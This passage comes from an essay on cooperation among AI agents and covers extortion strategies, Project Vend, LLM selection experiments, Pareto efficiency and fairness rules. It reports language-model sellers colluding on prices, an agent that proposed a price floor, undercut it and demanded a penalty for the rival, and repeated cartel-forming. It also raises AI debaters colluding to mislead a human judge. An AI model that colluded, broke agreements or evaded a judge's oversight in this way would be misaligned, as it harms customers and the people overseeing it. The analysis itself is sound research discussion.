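The always-cooperators decline first because they earn nothing from a defector, while tit-for-tat earns 9. If tit-for-tat still makes up more than about 6 per cent of the population once the always-cooperators have gone, it earns more than the defectors and recovers, and drift can then start again.

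Always-cooperators may also spread faster than they would by chance alone. Tit-for-tat has to keep track of its partner's moves, and if doing so lowers its payoff at all, always-cooperators do slightly better. Mistakes give them a further advantage, because one accidental defection can start a long cycle of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players, whereas always-cooperators never retaliate. According to *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, they can therefore easily invade a population of tit-for-tat players, and defectors soon undermine the resulting population.

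Regular contact with defectors helps protect cooperative populations because it gives tit-for-tat an advantage over always-cooperators. In the simulations in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), mutation, which keeps introducing new strategies, made cooperative populations more robust against neutral invasion, where a strategy that does equally well spreads by chance. A market where traders occasionally meet a cheat may therefore be safer than one where nobody has cheated for years.

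### Extortion

Constant defection earns the most against a partner who always cooperates, but more careful partners retaliate against it. An extortioner keeps those partners cooperating while leaving them a smaller share of the payoff. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can impose such unequal terms whatever the other does, a result that earlier work on the game had missed.

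In their example, the extortioner looks only at the previous round and then cooperates with a fixed probability. Over a long game, its average gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times its partner's. Press and Dyson derived the result with determinants, but there is a shorter argument. For each possible outcome of a round, take the extortioner's gain above 1 and subtract three times the partner's gain above 1:

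| Last round | Extortioner's gain above 1 | Partner's gain above 1 | Difference | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the extortioner's previous move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, plus the difference divided by 26. The difference therefore determines how much the extortioner's probability of cooperating rises or falls from one round to the next. These changes must average out to zero over a long game, because a probability cannot keep rising or falling forever. The differences must then average zero too, so the extortioner's average gain is three times its partner's. This ratio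 holds however the partner plays, although the partner can influence how much there is to divide.

Against an always-cooperator, only two of the four outcomes can occur. The extortioner switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26. In the long run, the switches in each direction must balance, so it cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The extortioner averages 41/11 (about 3.73) and the always-cooperator 21/11 (about 1.91). Their gains above 1 are therefore 30/11 and 10/11.

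Always defecting would have earned 5 a round from the same partner, so extortion is not the most profitable way to treat an agent that will cooperate regardless. Extortion is more useful against partners who look after their own interests. The two players' gains rise and fall together, so the best response to an extortioner who never changes its strategy is to cooperate every time. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner that demanded five times its partner's gain. The partner began by always defecting, then kept making small changes that raised its own score. In all ten runs, these changes led it to cooperate every time. The extortioner then earned 3.94 a round, the highest score its strategy allowed, and the partner earned 1.59.

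A partner who thinks the extortioner might relent can hold out for better terms, though both earn less while it does. Tit-for-tat holds out automatically. In a long game it earns the same as its partner, and two equal gains can be in a ratio of three to one only if both are zero. The two therefore end up defecting against each other, earning 1 a round, and they continue to do so if the extortioner's strategy is fixed.

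People do not reliably resist extortion by computer programs. Hilbe and colleagues' volunteers did, but *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played for longer and knew that their opponent was a computer. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated with extortionate programs about as often as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

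### How people treat cooperative machines

All of this assumes that agents take the opportunities niceness gives them, but people often decline to exploit one another even when they would gain from it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people show machines the same restraint. In one game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and taking 100 while leaving the first player nothing. The equal split was chosen by 75 per cent of participants when a human had trusted them and 34 per cent when an AI agent had. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, 49 per cent cooperated with a human and 36 per cent with an AI agent.

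Distrust does not explain the gap. In the trust game, 83 per cent of second players expected a machine to cooperate, and 79 per cent expected a human to. Nor does a wish to beat the machine explain it. In another game run by Karpus and colleagues, defecting against a cooperator would put a player ahead of their partner but lower the player's own payoff, and people cooperated almost as often with machines (80 per cent) as with humans (86 per cent). In a further game, participants knew that their partner had taken a risk for them with no chance of profiting from it. Only 22 per cent repaid a machine, compared with 43 per cent who repaid a human, and people felt less guilty about exploiting a machine than a human.

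Some participants learned that the agent was earning money for an institution, and they still exploited it in the trust game. This counts against the explanation that people exploit a program only because it has no use for money and taking its points harms nobody. The evidence from the trust game is strong, but the difference in the prisoner's dilemma is smaller and would be weak evidence on its own.

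The effect also varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 participants in Japan and compared the results with those from the earlier American sample. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated equally often with humans and machines. In the trust game, 66 per cent repaid a human's trust and 56 per cent a machine's, a difference that chance could explain. Japanese participants also reported much more guilt than Americans after exploiting a machine, 2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. People in Japan do not seem to single machines out for exploitation, but an agent that always cooperated would still lose a great deal to them, since 44 per cent of the Japanese second players kept everything when a machine had trusted them.

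### Selection among language models

Language models can stand in for the two types in the selection argument. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six model set-ups play every combination of partners in four games that reward defection, including the prisoner's dilemma, and instructed each model to maximise its own points. In games played once, the newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

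On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, GPT-4o scored −0.13 and the other models scored between 0.09 and 0.14. The others did better than universal defection only because they could exploit GPT-4o. Tewolde and colleagues then used the replicator equation to let the more successful models become more common. As in the population of always-cooperators and always-defectors, selection removed the most cooperative model, GPT-4o, and left the rest worse off. The average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

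However, GPT-4o may not have been especially kind. In some cases its reasoning identified the choice that would earn more whatever the others did, but it then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". The result is better evidence about how selection affects cooperative acts than about how it affects kind motives, because an owner who compares agents by their earnings would drop both a generous agent and an erratic one.

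Selection instead raised average scores when Tewolde and colleagues let models play the same partners repeatedly, delegate their moves to a mediator with publicly known rules, or sign contracts to pay one another for particular actions. With repetition, the average rose from 0.59 in the original mix of models to 0.99 after selection. It rose from 0.70 to 1.00 with mediators and from 0.80 to 1.00 with contracts. Each arrangement lets a model make its cooperation conditional on what others do, so models that refuse to cooperate do worse as a result. Excessive niceness was still a disadvantage. Under contracts, Claude was sometimes too generous and scored 0.56 in the original mix, though it scored 0.80 once GPT-4o and the small Qwen model, which both occasionally defected, had become rarer.

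### An agent that gave away its stock

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with instructions to make a profit, but the shop lost money. Anthropic's own account, *Project Vend*, describes how employees messaged the agent, nicknamed Claudius, and talked it into giving them many discount codes. It also gave some goods away free, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. An employee asked whether a 25 per cent staff discount made sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

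Claudius, a Claude agent that ran a shop, was a poor shopkeeper in several ways, one of which was giving in to persistent customers. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests, but this cannot fully explain Claudius's failures. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, Claudius only promised to bear the request in mind. A kind agent would have made that sale, since it would have benefited both sides.

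Better models and tools reduced the losses without removing the weakness. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase of the experiment in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, used software that showed what each item had cost, and answered to a second AI agent acting as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, shared many of its faults, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic found that requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more. The business largely stopped having loss-making weeks, although staff who set out to trick Claudius still could.

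These customers were colleagues enjoying a game, and some were deliberately looking for faults, so the shop shows what determined people can get from such an agent, not how often ordinary customers would try. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects few people to deploy an exploitable altruist, but Anthropic did deploy one, and when it proved exploitable, the company kept it running and added procedures around it. The pressure against niceness may often lead owners to restrict what an agent can give away while leaving its underlying tendency unchanged.

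### When niceness pays

Always-cooperators earn 3 a round from each other, the highest average any pair of players can reach. They do badly against defectors, so they can prosper if they mostly meet each other. Suppose each agent meets its own type with probability *r* and otherwise meets someone at random, and let *x* be the share of always-cooperators in the population. Always-cooperators then out-earn always-defectors when *r* is greater than (1 + *x*)/(3 + *x*). This threshold is about one third when cooperators are rare and rises to about one half when nearly everyone is a cooperator.

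*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes how clusters of cooperators can hold out against defectors without memory or retaliation when agents deal only with their neighbours on a grid. If each agent plays four neighbours, a cooperator on the straight edge of a cluster earns 9, from three cooperating neighbours and one defector. The defector across the border earns 8, but a defector that appears inside the cluster earns 20.

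The protection also depends on how agents change their strategies. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, simulated the four test agents and a fifth strategy on networks. Always-cooperators never survived when players imitated one another in pairs. When players instead chose the strategy that would score highest in their current surroundings, all five strategies could coexist, provided the temptation to defect was large enough or some players had many more neighbours than others.

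Someone may also keep running nice agents regardless of what they earn. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review models in which a small fraction of unconditional cooperators was enough to stabilise cooperation in a population that adapts around them, though the benefit depended on the strength of selection. They also cite an experiment in which steady cooperators had a similar effect on more selfish people. In the models, selection could not remove the cooperators because their behaviour was fixed. A public body might run such agents at a loss for their effect on others, but a company whose agent competes for customers has much less reason to do so.

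Hard bargaining can be pointless for a time in a friendly market. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Some employees asked their agents to be friendly and others asked them to bargain hard, but aggressive instructions produced no statistically significant gain in prices or in the chance of a sale. The traders were volunteers dealing with colleagues, and Anthropic says it had not made the market especially competitive. The model's ability mattered more than its bargaining style. The stronger of two Claude models sold the same item for about $2.70 more and bought it for about $2.50 less, and the people with the weaker model did not notice they were doing worse. An agent can therefore steadily lose out even when nobody it deals with behaves badly.

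Cooperative strategies that win in populations with aggressive ones are usually conditional. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four recent language models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated selection among them. Starting from equal numbers, the cooperative strategies won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral ones for the other two. With the standard prompt, the cooperative strategies cooperated with one another at least 99 per cent of the time, but with aggressive strategies only between 3 and 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When two thirds of the population began as aggressive and one move in ten went wrong, aggressive strategies took over in about 65 per cent of runs on average, which is roughly their starting share, so cooperating no longer gave an advantage.

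Unconditional niceness can also survive without protection in games where fighting leaves an agent worse off than conceding. Suppose agents meet at random to play Bach or Stravinsky, take either position with equal chance, and either always give way or always insist. Two agents of the same type fail to coordinate and earn nothing. When the types differ, the one who gives way averages 1.5 and the one who insists averages 3. If a share *g* of the population gives way, those agents average 1.5(1 − *g*) and the insisters average 3*g*. These are equal when *g* is one third, and selection pushes the population back towards that share from either side, so always-cooperators persist. The population still does badly, because 5 pairs in 9 fail to coordinate and everyone averages 1, while pairs who always met at Bach would average 2.5 each.

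Conceding to a fixed extortioner is also the better choice, since an always-cooperator earns 1.91 a round from it and tit-for-tat ends up with 1. In each of these cases, the agent would get less by refusing than by conceding. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a defector, however, conceding earns 0 and refusing earns 1. For concession to make sense, the other side's behaviour must also not depend on the agent's willingness to concede. If the other party makes demands because it expects the agent to yield, as someone who makes threats may do, a small concession now can lead to more demands later. Claudius's discounts spread in much this way, when other customers used the codes it had given out to lower prices it had already quoted them.

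## Pareto efficiency as a criterion

When Claudius failed to take up a customer's generous offer for some soft drinks, both the shop and the customer lost out. Perhaps an agent is cooperative if it avoids such waste, so that the outcomes it helps bring about tend to be Pareto-efficient, meaning no party could do better without another doing worse. This definition requires no sacrifice, so owners should find it easier to accept than one based on kindness.

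### Waste in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent and its partner repeat the prisoner's dilemma many times, and we plot the agent's average payoff per round on the horizontal axis and the partner's on the vertical. The four possible outcomes of a round are the points (3,3), (5,0), (0,5) and (1,1). By mixing these outcomes in different proportions, the players can reach any point in the kite that has them as corners. The efficient points are those on the edges from (3,3) to (5,0) and from (3,3) to (0,5). At any other point in the kite, both players could gain at once.

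Mutual defection is therefore the only inefficient corner. Exploitation is efficient, because a player who gets 0 while the other gets 5 can gain only if the exploiter loses. An always-cooperator can reach only (3,3), (0,5) and the edge between them, so in this game its outcomes are always efficient, however badly its partner treats it. This includes its average results against the extortioner. Pareto efficiency tests for waste, regardless of how the players divide their gains.

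The test for Pareto efficiency has to cover the whole interaction. When two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other after a mistake, each round is efficient on its own, but both players would have earned more from steady cooperation.

Ignoring how gains are divided has the advantage that nobody has to compare one party's gains with another's. An observer of the hospital and the insurer would need to know only what each prefers.

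### From a pair of agents to one

Efficiency describes the outcome two agents reach together, whereas cooperativeness is supposed to be a tendency of a single agent. In Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that always gives way reaches an efficient outcome with one that always insists, but not with a copy of itself, so it can't be called efficient or inefficient on its own.

Agents can also reach a Pareto-inefficient outcome when both care about the common good. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that jointly provide a service, which is only as good as the worse of their two contributions. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, from 0 to 7, plus a bonus of 4 for making the lower-quality contribution, which they split if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. An agent can gain in the same way by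 going one level lower whenever both choose the same level above 0. In the only equilibrium, both therefore choose 0 and get 2 each, even though both care a great deal about quality.

To turn efficiency into a property of one agent, an observer can pair the agent with a copy of itself or with a range of partners. In a long prisoner's dilemma without mistakes, the four test agents do as follows:

| Agent | Efficient with a copy of itself? | Number of the four agents with which it is efficient | Own average payoff across the four |
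|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperator | Yes | 4 | 1.98 |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | 2 | 2.00 |
| Extortioner | No | 1 | 1.68 |
| Always-defector | No | 1 | 2.00 |

Pairing agents with copies of themselves gives a sensible classification here, and it is a realistic test for software, since many owners may run the same model. But an agent can easily pass this test and still be of little use to other agents. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a program that reads its partner's code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It is perfectly efficient with a copy but defects on every other agent, including an always-cooperator. In Bach or Stravinsky, the always-cooperator, the always-defector and tit-for-tat all earn nothing with their copies.

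Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, judge an agent by pairing it with an ideal partner instead of a copy. They call a pair's behaviour cooperative if it maximises the sum of the two payoffs, and one agent's behaviour cooperative if at least one possible partner would complete such a pair. In the prisoner's dilemma, this definition also admits the always-cooperator and tit-for-tat and excludes the other two. In the uneven Bach or Stravinsky, however, meeting at Bach gives the largest sum. A first player who always goes to Bach therefore counts as cooperative, because some possible partner would go there too, while a second player who always goes to Stravinsky does not.

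Testing an agent with many partners prevents it from relying on a copy or an ideal partner, but the result depends on what the observer measures. The always-cooperator gets a perfect score for efficiency, partly because outcomes in which partners exploit it count as efficient. The agent's own earnings are no better a measure, since the always-defector earns as much on average as tit-for-tat. Its gains from the always-cooperator make up for its losses with other partners.

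### The Concordia contest

An agent's own earnings can still measure cooperation if the test includes only situations in which taking the opportunities for mutual gain that arise is both necessary and sufficient for doing well. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* takes this approach in defining cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve mutual gains across settings and partners. A prisoner's dilemma against an always-cooperator would not qualify, since the agent would earn more by defecting.

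To build such situations, the designers decided in advance which strategies were cooperative, so they didn't have to compare different parties' gains. They then tested each agent in two kinds of group. In one, a few outsiders joined a majority made up of copies of the agent, which showed whether cooperation among the copies could survive uncooperative outsiders. In the other, the agent was the outsider and had to adapt to the group's habits.

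The contest took place in 2024 with 25 teams. All had to use the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2, and wrote only the code around it. Their agents chose pubs with friends who had different favourites, haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated a defensive alliance between villages, and played games such as the prisoner's dilemma on a reality show. The teams did not know the final versions of these scenarios or the identities of the other players in advance.

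The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five clearly outperformed the organisers' baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade. This suggests that the contest measured capability at least as much as propensity, because an agent can be willing to cooperate and still fail to persuade others to strike.

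In the final round, the five leading agents and the baseline played one another. The agent that had led the first phase came last, behind the baseline, and the agent that had been fourth won. Noise may explain some of the change, since the leaders' ratings had been close. Today's models are much stronger than Gemma 2, so the low average doesn't indicate what they can do. But the reversal illustrates a lasting problem with scoring agents across many partners, since the ranking can change with the choice of partners.

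An observer could avoid this problem by asking whether an agent looks for and proposes mutual gains, so that a partner's refusal would not count against it. But proposals are poor evidence of cooperativeness unless the agent also honours them. In July 2026 the testing company Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines in a simulated San Francisco street. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the models $1.50 a bottle, and argued that all three would profit. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched the cut, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

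### Many efficient agreements

An agent that wants an efficient agreement still has to decide which one to propose. The folk theorems, a family of results about repeated games, show how wide the choice is. If the players care enough about the future, the repeated game has an equilibrium for any average payoffs they could reach together, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to if they all acted against it.

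In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get 1 by defecting, so every point of the kite at which both players get more than 1 can be an equilibrium. The efficient ones lie along the two upper edges, from nearly (1, 4.33) through (3,3) to nearly (4.33, 1). Suppose both players cooperate for two rounds, then the first defects while the second cooperates in the third, and they keep repeating this pattern. The first player averages 3.67 and the second averages 2. If any departure from the pattern leads to mutual defection forever, the second player still does better by complying than by deviating, as long as the chance of another round is at least three quarters. The arrangement is therefore efficient and stable, even though it clearly favours the first player.

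In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, any fixed timetable of Bach evenings and Stravinsky evenings is an equilibrium, even for impatient agents, because nobody gains by going to the other concert alone. Every such timetable is also efficient. Two agents who care only about efficiency therefore have no reason to prefer one timetable to another, and if they adopt different ones, they will miss each other on some evenings. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point by calling the theory of repeated games "an existence theory, not a selection theory". To choose among efficient agreements, agents need a further principle, such as fairness.

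### Efficiency for whom

Rival sellers face something like a prisoner's dilemma when they set prices, where charging a high price is the cooperative move. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a market in which four sellers each earn 0.08 a period at the competitive price and 0.20 at the price a monopolist would set. If three of them charge the monopoly price, the fourth can undercut them and earn 0.34, which leaves the others with 0.08 each. As in the prisoner's dilemma, sellers who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate, but their customers then pay the higher price.

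Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that programs could learn to do this without communicating. Their sellers used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. According to Lee, these programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, punish a rival that undercut them, and then return to the high price. Bichler and colleagues report that later researchers found the result depended on how the programs explored and whether all sellers used the same program.

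Language models need much less practice to collude. Lee told small models from four companies to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning coordination or letting them communicate. Most markets that settled did so within about 30 periods. When all four sellers were copies of the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72 per cent, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek captured 24 per cent. But when two DeepSeek sellers shared a market with two Gemini sellers, the DeepSeek sellers captured 87 per cent. Gemini started with a high price and, once the market had settled, cut its price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. Anyone who had tested the DeepSeek model only with copies of itself would have badly underestimated how much it could profit from collusion.

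GPT-5 Nano, which almost always defected in Affonso's games, did not make its market competitive either. Four copies let prices drift above the monopoly level, until so many customers stopped buying that the sellers gained nothing overall. This outcome was inefficient by any measure, because buyers and sellers would both have been better off with a cartel.

Successful collusion is harder to classify. In Lee's market, moving from competition to a perfect cartel raises the sellers' combined profit by about 0.48 a period and costs buyers about 0.66. Buyers could in principle pay the sellers to lower their prices and leave everyone better off, so the cartel fails the Pareto test if such payments are possible. Such payments are rarely possible when thousands of customers deal with a few shops. Without them, a price cut helps buyers but hurts sellers, so the cartel price passes the Pareto test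 even when buyers' payoffs are counted. An objection to the cartel has to count those payoffs, but it also has to rest on how buyers and sellers divide the gains.

Collusion also depends on how owners set up their agents. Bichler and colleagues tested language models in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer and most ordinary learning programs end up charging close to cost. Models that saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every period still kept prices high. Models that worked from summaries of their own results and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards cost. Among changes made one at a time in a related market, hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices most. The differences Lee found between models therefore apply to one set-up, and an owner could probably make the same model more or less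 collusive by changing what it sees.

Larger models have formed cartels openly when they could write to each other. Inc. Russia reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six runs of the July test and broke 11 deals, compared with two for Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The models in the July test knew that they were in a simulation, and there were too few runs to compare them precisely. But the cases show how much the interests of partners and outsiders can differ. An agent that keeps its word to a cartel is a better partner than Sol was, but Sol's customers saved a cent a bottle.

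Outsiders other than buyers may also depend on agents refusing to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that some proposals for making AI safe rely on competition between AI systems, such as having two of them argue opposite sides before a human judge. If the two systems found an arrangement that suited them both, it could be Pareto efficient for them and leave the judge with no reliable way to find out which side was right.

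## Fairness of outcomes as a criterion

Two agents that want to avoid waste still have to choose among many efficient agreements, and a fairness rule is meant to determine which one they choose. Under this definition, an agent is cooperative if it tends to bring about outcomes that are efficient and divide the gains fairly. A prisoner's dilemma outcome in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 0 would no longer qualify. But people have several ideas of fairness, and economists have expressed the main ones as different welfare functions.

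### Four rules for sharing gains

Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the payoffs that two players would get from an agreement, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be what they would get if they failed to agree. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the most that each could get from any agreement. Stastny and colleagues compare four rules:

| Rule | Agreement it selects |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The one with the largest *v*₁ + *v*₂ |
| Egalitarian | The efficient one with the largest minimum of *v*₁ − *d*₁ and *v*₂ − *d*₂ |
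| Nash | The one with the largest (*v*₁ − *d*₁) × (*v*₂ − *d*₂) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The efficient one where (*v*₁ − *d*₁)/(*v*₂ − *d*₂) equals (*m*₁ − *d*₁)/(*m*₂ − *d*₂) |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both players the same fraction of the largest gain each could hope for. In the uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, players who miss each other get 0, so *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both 0. If the friends can also toss a coin that both of them see, the rules compare these results:

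| Result | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet at Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Meet at Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Toss a coin | 3, 1.5 on average | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian rule selects Bach, the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky and the Nash rule selects the coin toss. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also selects the coin toss, because it gives each player three quarters of their maximum. In repeated play, taking turns gives the same average payoffs as a coin toss, and *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that human players typically settle on taking turns.

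All four rules select efficient agreements, and all are impartial, meaning that it makes no difference which player is called first. They differ in three other properties that people might want from a fairness rule:

| Rule | Ignores the units of payoffs | Ignores the loss of options it did not select | Never harms anyone when an option improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | No |
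| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | In part |

Doubling the second player's numbers illustrates the first property. The two meetings are then worth (4,2) and (2,4). The second player's preferences haven't changed, but the utilitarian rule now ranks the two concerts equally, and the egalitarian rule selects the coin toss instead of Stravinsky. The other two rules still select the coin toss.

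For the second property, suppose the friends meet every evening and Bach is available on at most two evenings in three. They can still take equal turns, and the Nash rule still selects that arrangement. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now selects Bach on only 4 evenings in 11, because the first player's highest possible payoff has fallen from 4 to 3.33.

The third property fails if an improvement in one player's options can leave the other worse off. Suppose the value of Bach to the first player rises from 4 to 8. The Nash rule then selects Bach on five evenings in six, and the second player's average falls from 1.5 to 1.17. Stastny and colleagues credit the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with this property, but here it also lowers the second player's average, to 1.4. The rule guarantees only that a player whose own options improve does not end up worse off, provided the other player's maximum stays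 the same.

The rules' results also depend on what each player would get without an agreement. If the first player could stay at home with a recording worth 1, the four rules would all give different answers: Bach every evening (utilitarian), on three evenings in four (Nash), on four in seven (Kalai–Smorodinsky) or on one in three (egalitarian). *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models in small games, instead measures gains from each player's lowest payoff in the game, so the recording would not affect the Nash rule's result, which would still be equal turns.

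### Fair agents that miss each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, all four rules select mutual cooperation, so steady cooperation in that game does not reveal which rule an agent follows. The rules do disagree about how bad the other outcomes are, as these results from long games show:

| Pair | Payoffs per round | Sum | Minimum | Product of gains above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat and always-cooperator | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
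| Extortioner and always-cooperator | 3.73, 1.91 | 5.64 | 1.91 | 2.48 |
| Always-defector and always-cooperator | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | Ruled out |
| Always-defector and tit-for-tat | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The Nash rule excludes the third result because the always-cooperator would be better off with no agreement. Cooperating with a determined defector improves the outcome when judged by the sum of the payoffs, which rises from 2 to 5, but worsens it when judged by the lower payoff, which falls from 1 to 0. Whether the always-cooperator or tit-for-tat deals more fairly with a defector therefore depends on the rule used.

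In Bach or Stravinsky, a selfish agent can look fair. A first player who always insists on Bach makes the same choice as a utilitarian, and a second player who always insists on Stravinsky makes the same choice as an egalitarian. An observer can distinguish principle from self-interest only by having the agents swap roles. A utilitarian still chooses Bach as the second player, even though it then earns 1 instead of 2.

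Sincere agents can fail too. If the first player follows the utilitarian rule and the second the egalitarian rule, they go to different concerts and both get 0. The same happens if they swap rules, except that each then goes to the concert it likes less. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Neither agent is selfish or confused about the game, and either would have done well with a partner that shared its rule.

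Fairness still rules out some demands. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two equilibria with payoffs of (15,10) and (1,11). The second player has no impartial argument for holding out for the extra point, because swapping the players' positions in the second outcome gives (11,1), and both players do better under (15,10). An observer can therefore check whether any impartial rule supports an agent's demand without knowing which fair rule is right.

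### Envy and guilt

An agent may also dislike inequality itself, as many people do. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for this in 1999, which Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, apply to AI. If an agent gets *x* and its partner gets *y*, the agent values the outcome at

*x* − *α*(*y* − *x*) when it has less than its partner, and

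*x* − *β*(*x* − *y*) when it has at least as much.

The weight *α* measures envy and *β* measures guilt. Typical estimates for people are 0.6 to 1.0 for envy and 0.2 to 0.3 for guilt.

These two weights can produce behaviour close to tit-for-tat, which a fixed weight on the partner's payoff cannot. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 − 5*β* and cooperating is worth 3, so an agent whose guilt weight *β* is at least 0.4 cooperates with cooperators. It never cooperates with a partner it expects to defect, because cooperating would leave it with 0 and its partner with 5.

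But envy can also destroy value. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Suppose the sum is 10 and the offer is *s*. A responder with an envy weight of 0.5 values a low offer at *s* − 0.5(10 − 2*s*), or 2*s* − 5, which is negative when *s* is below 2.5. It therefore turns down an offer of 2, and the players lose all 10. With an envy weight of 1, it would turn down anything below 3.33. A player with an envy weight of 0.5 would also rather sit alone than go to Bach as the second player, because it values getting 1 while its friend gets 4 at −0.5.

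A proposer who knows the lowest offer the responder will accept will offer just that, so nothing is lost and the responder gets more than it would have without envy. Value is lost when the proposer misjudges this limit, and the responder can reduce the loss by refusing low offers only some of the time. A proposer with a guilt weight below 0.5 prefers to keep as much as the responder will allow, so typical human guilt would not by itself produce an equal split.

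Corazzini and colleagues estimated an envy weight of 0.45 and a guilt weight of 0.54 for Gemma-7B, a small Google model. The model made generous offers, as a guilt weight above 0.5 predicts. It also accepted almost any positive offer, which makes the envy estimate doubtful, since a weight of 0.45 implies refusing anything below about 24% of the sum. The sums were between 2 and 10, in whole numbers, so even the smallest positive offer was often a sizeable share.

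Larger models also tend to make moderate offers. Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent in ultimatum games, compared with a human average of 40 per cent. In the Nash demand game, two players each name a share and get it only if the shares total no more than the whole. Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 per cent. These demands look fair but can also waste value, because two players who each ask for 41 per cent leave 18 per cent unclaimed.

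### Agents trained under different rules

Stastny and colleagues tested how separately trained agents fare together in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the repeated uneven Bach or Stravinsky, and two games in which players move around a grid collecting coins. In the ordinary coin game, a player gains 1 point for each coin it collects and loses 2 whenever the other player collects a coin of the first player's colour. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the players have one obvious way to cooperate, which is to collect only coins of their own colour.

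The second coin game adds a dispute about shares. Players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, and always doing so gives the largest total but benefits one player more. Each player can also collect certain coins of its own colour alone. An egalitarian rule would let the disadvantaged player take some of its own coins without retaliation.

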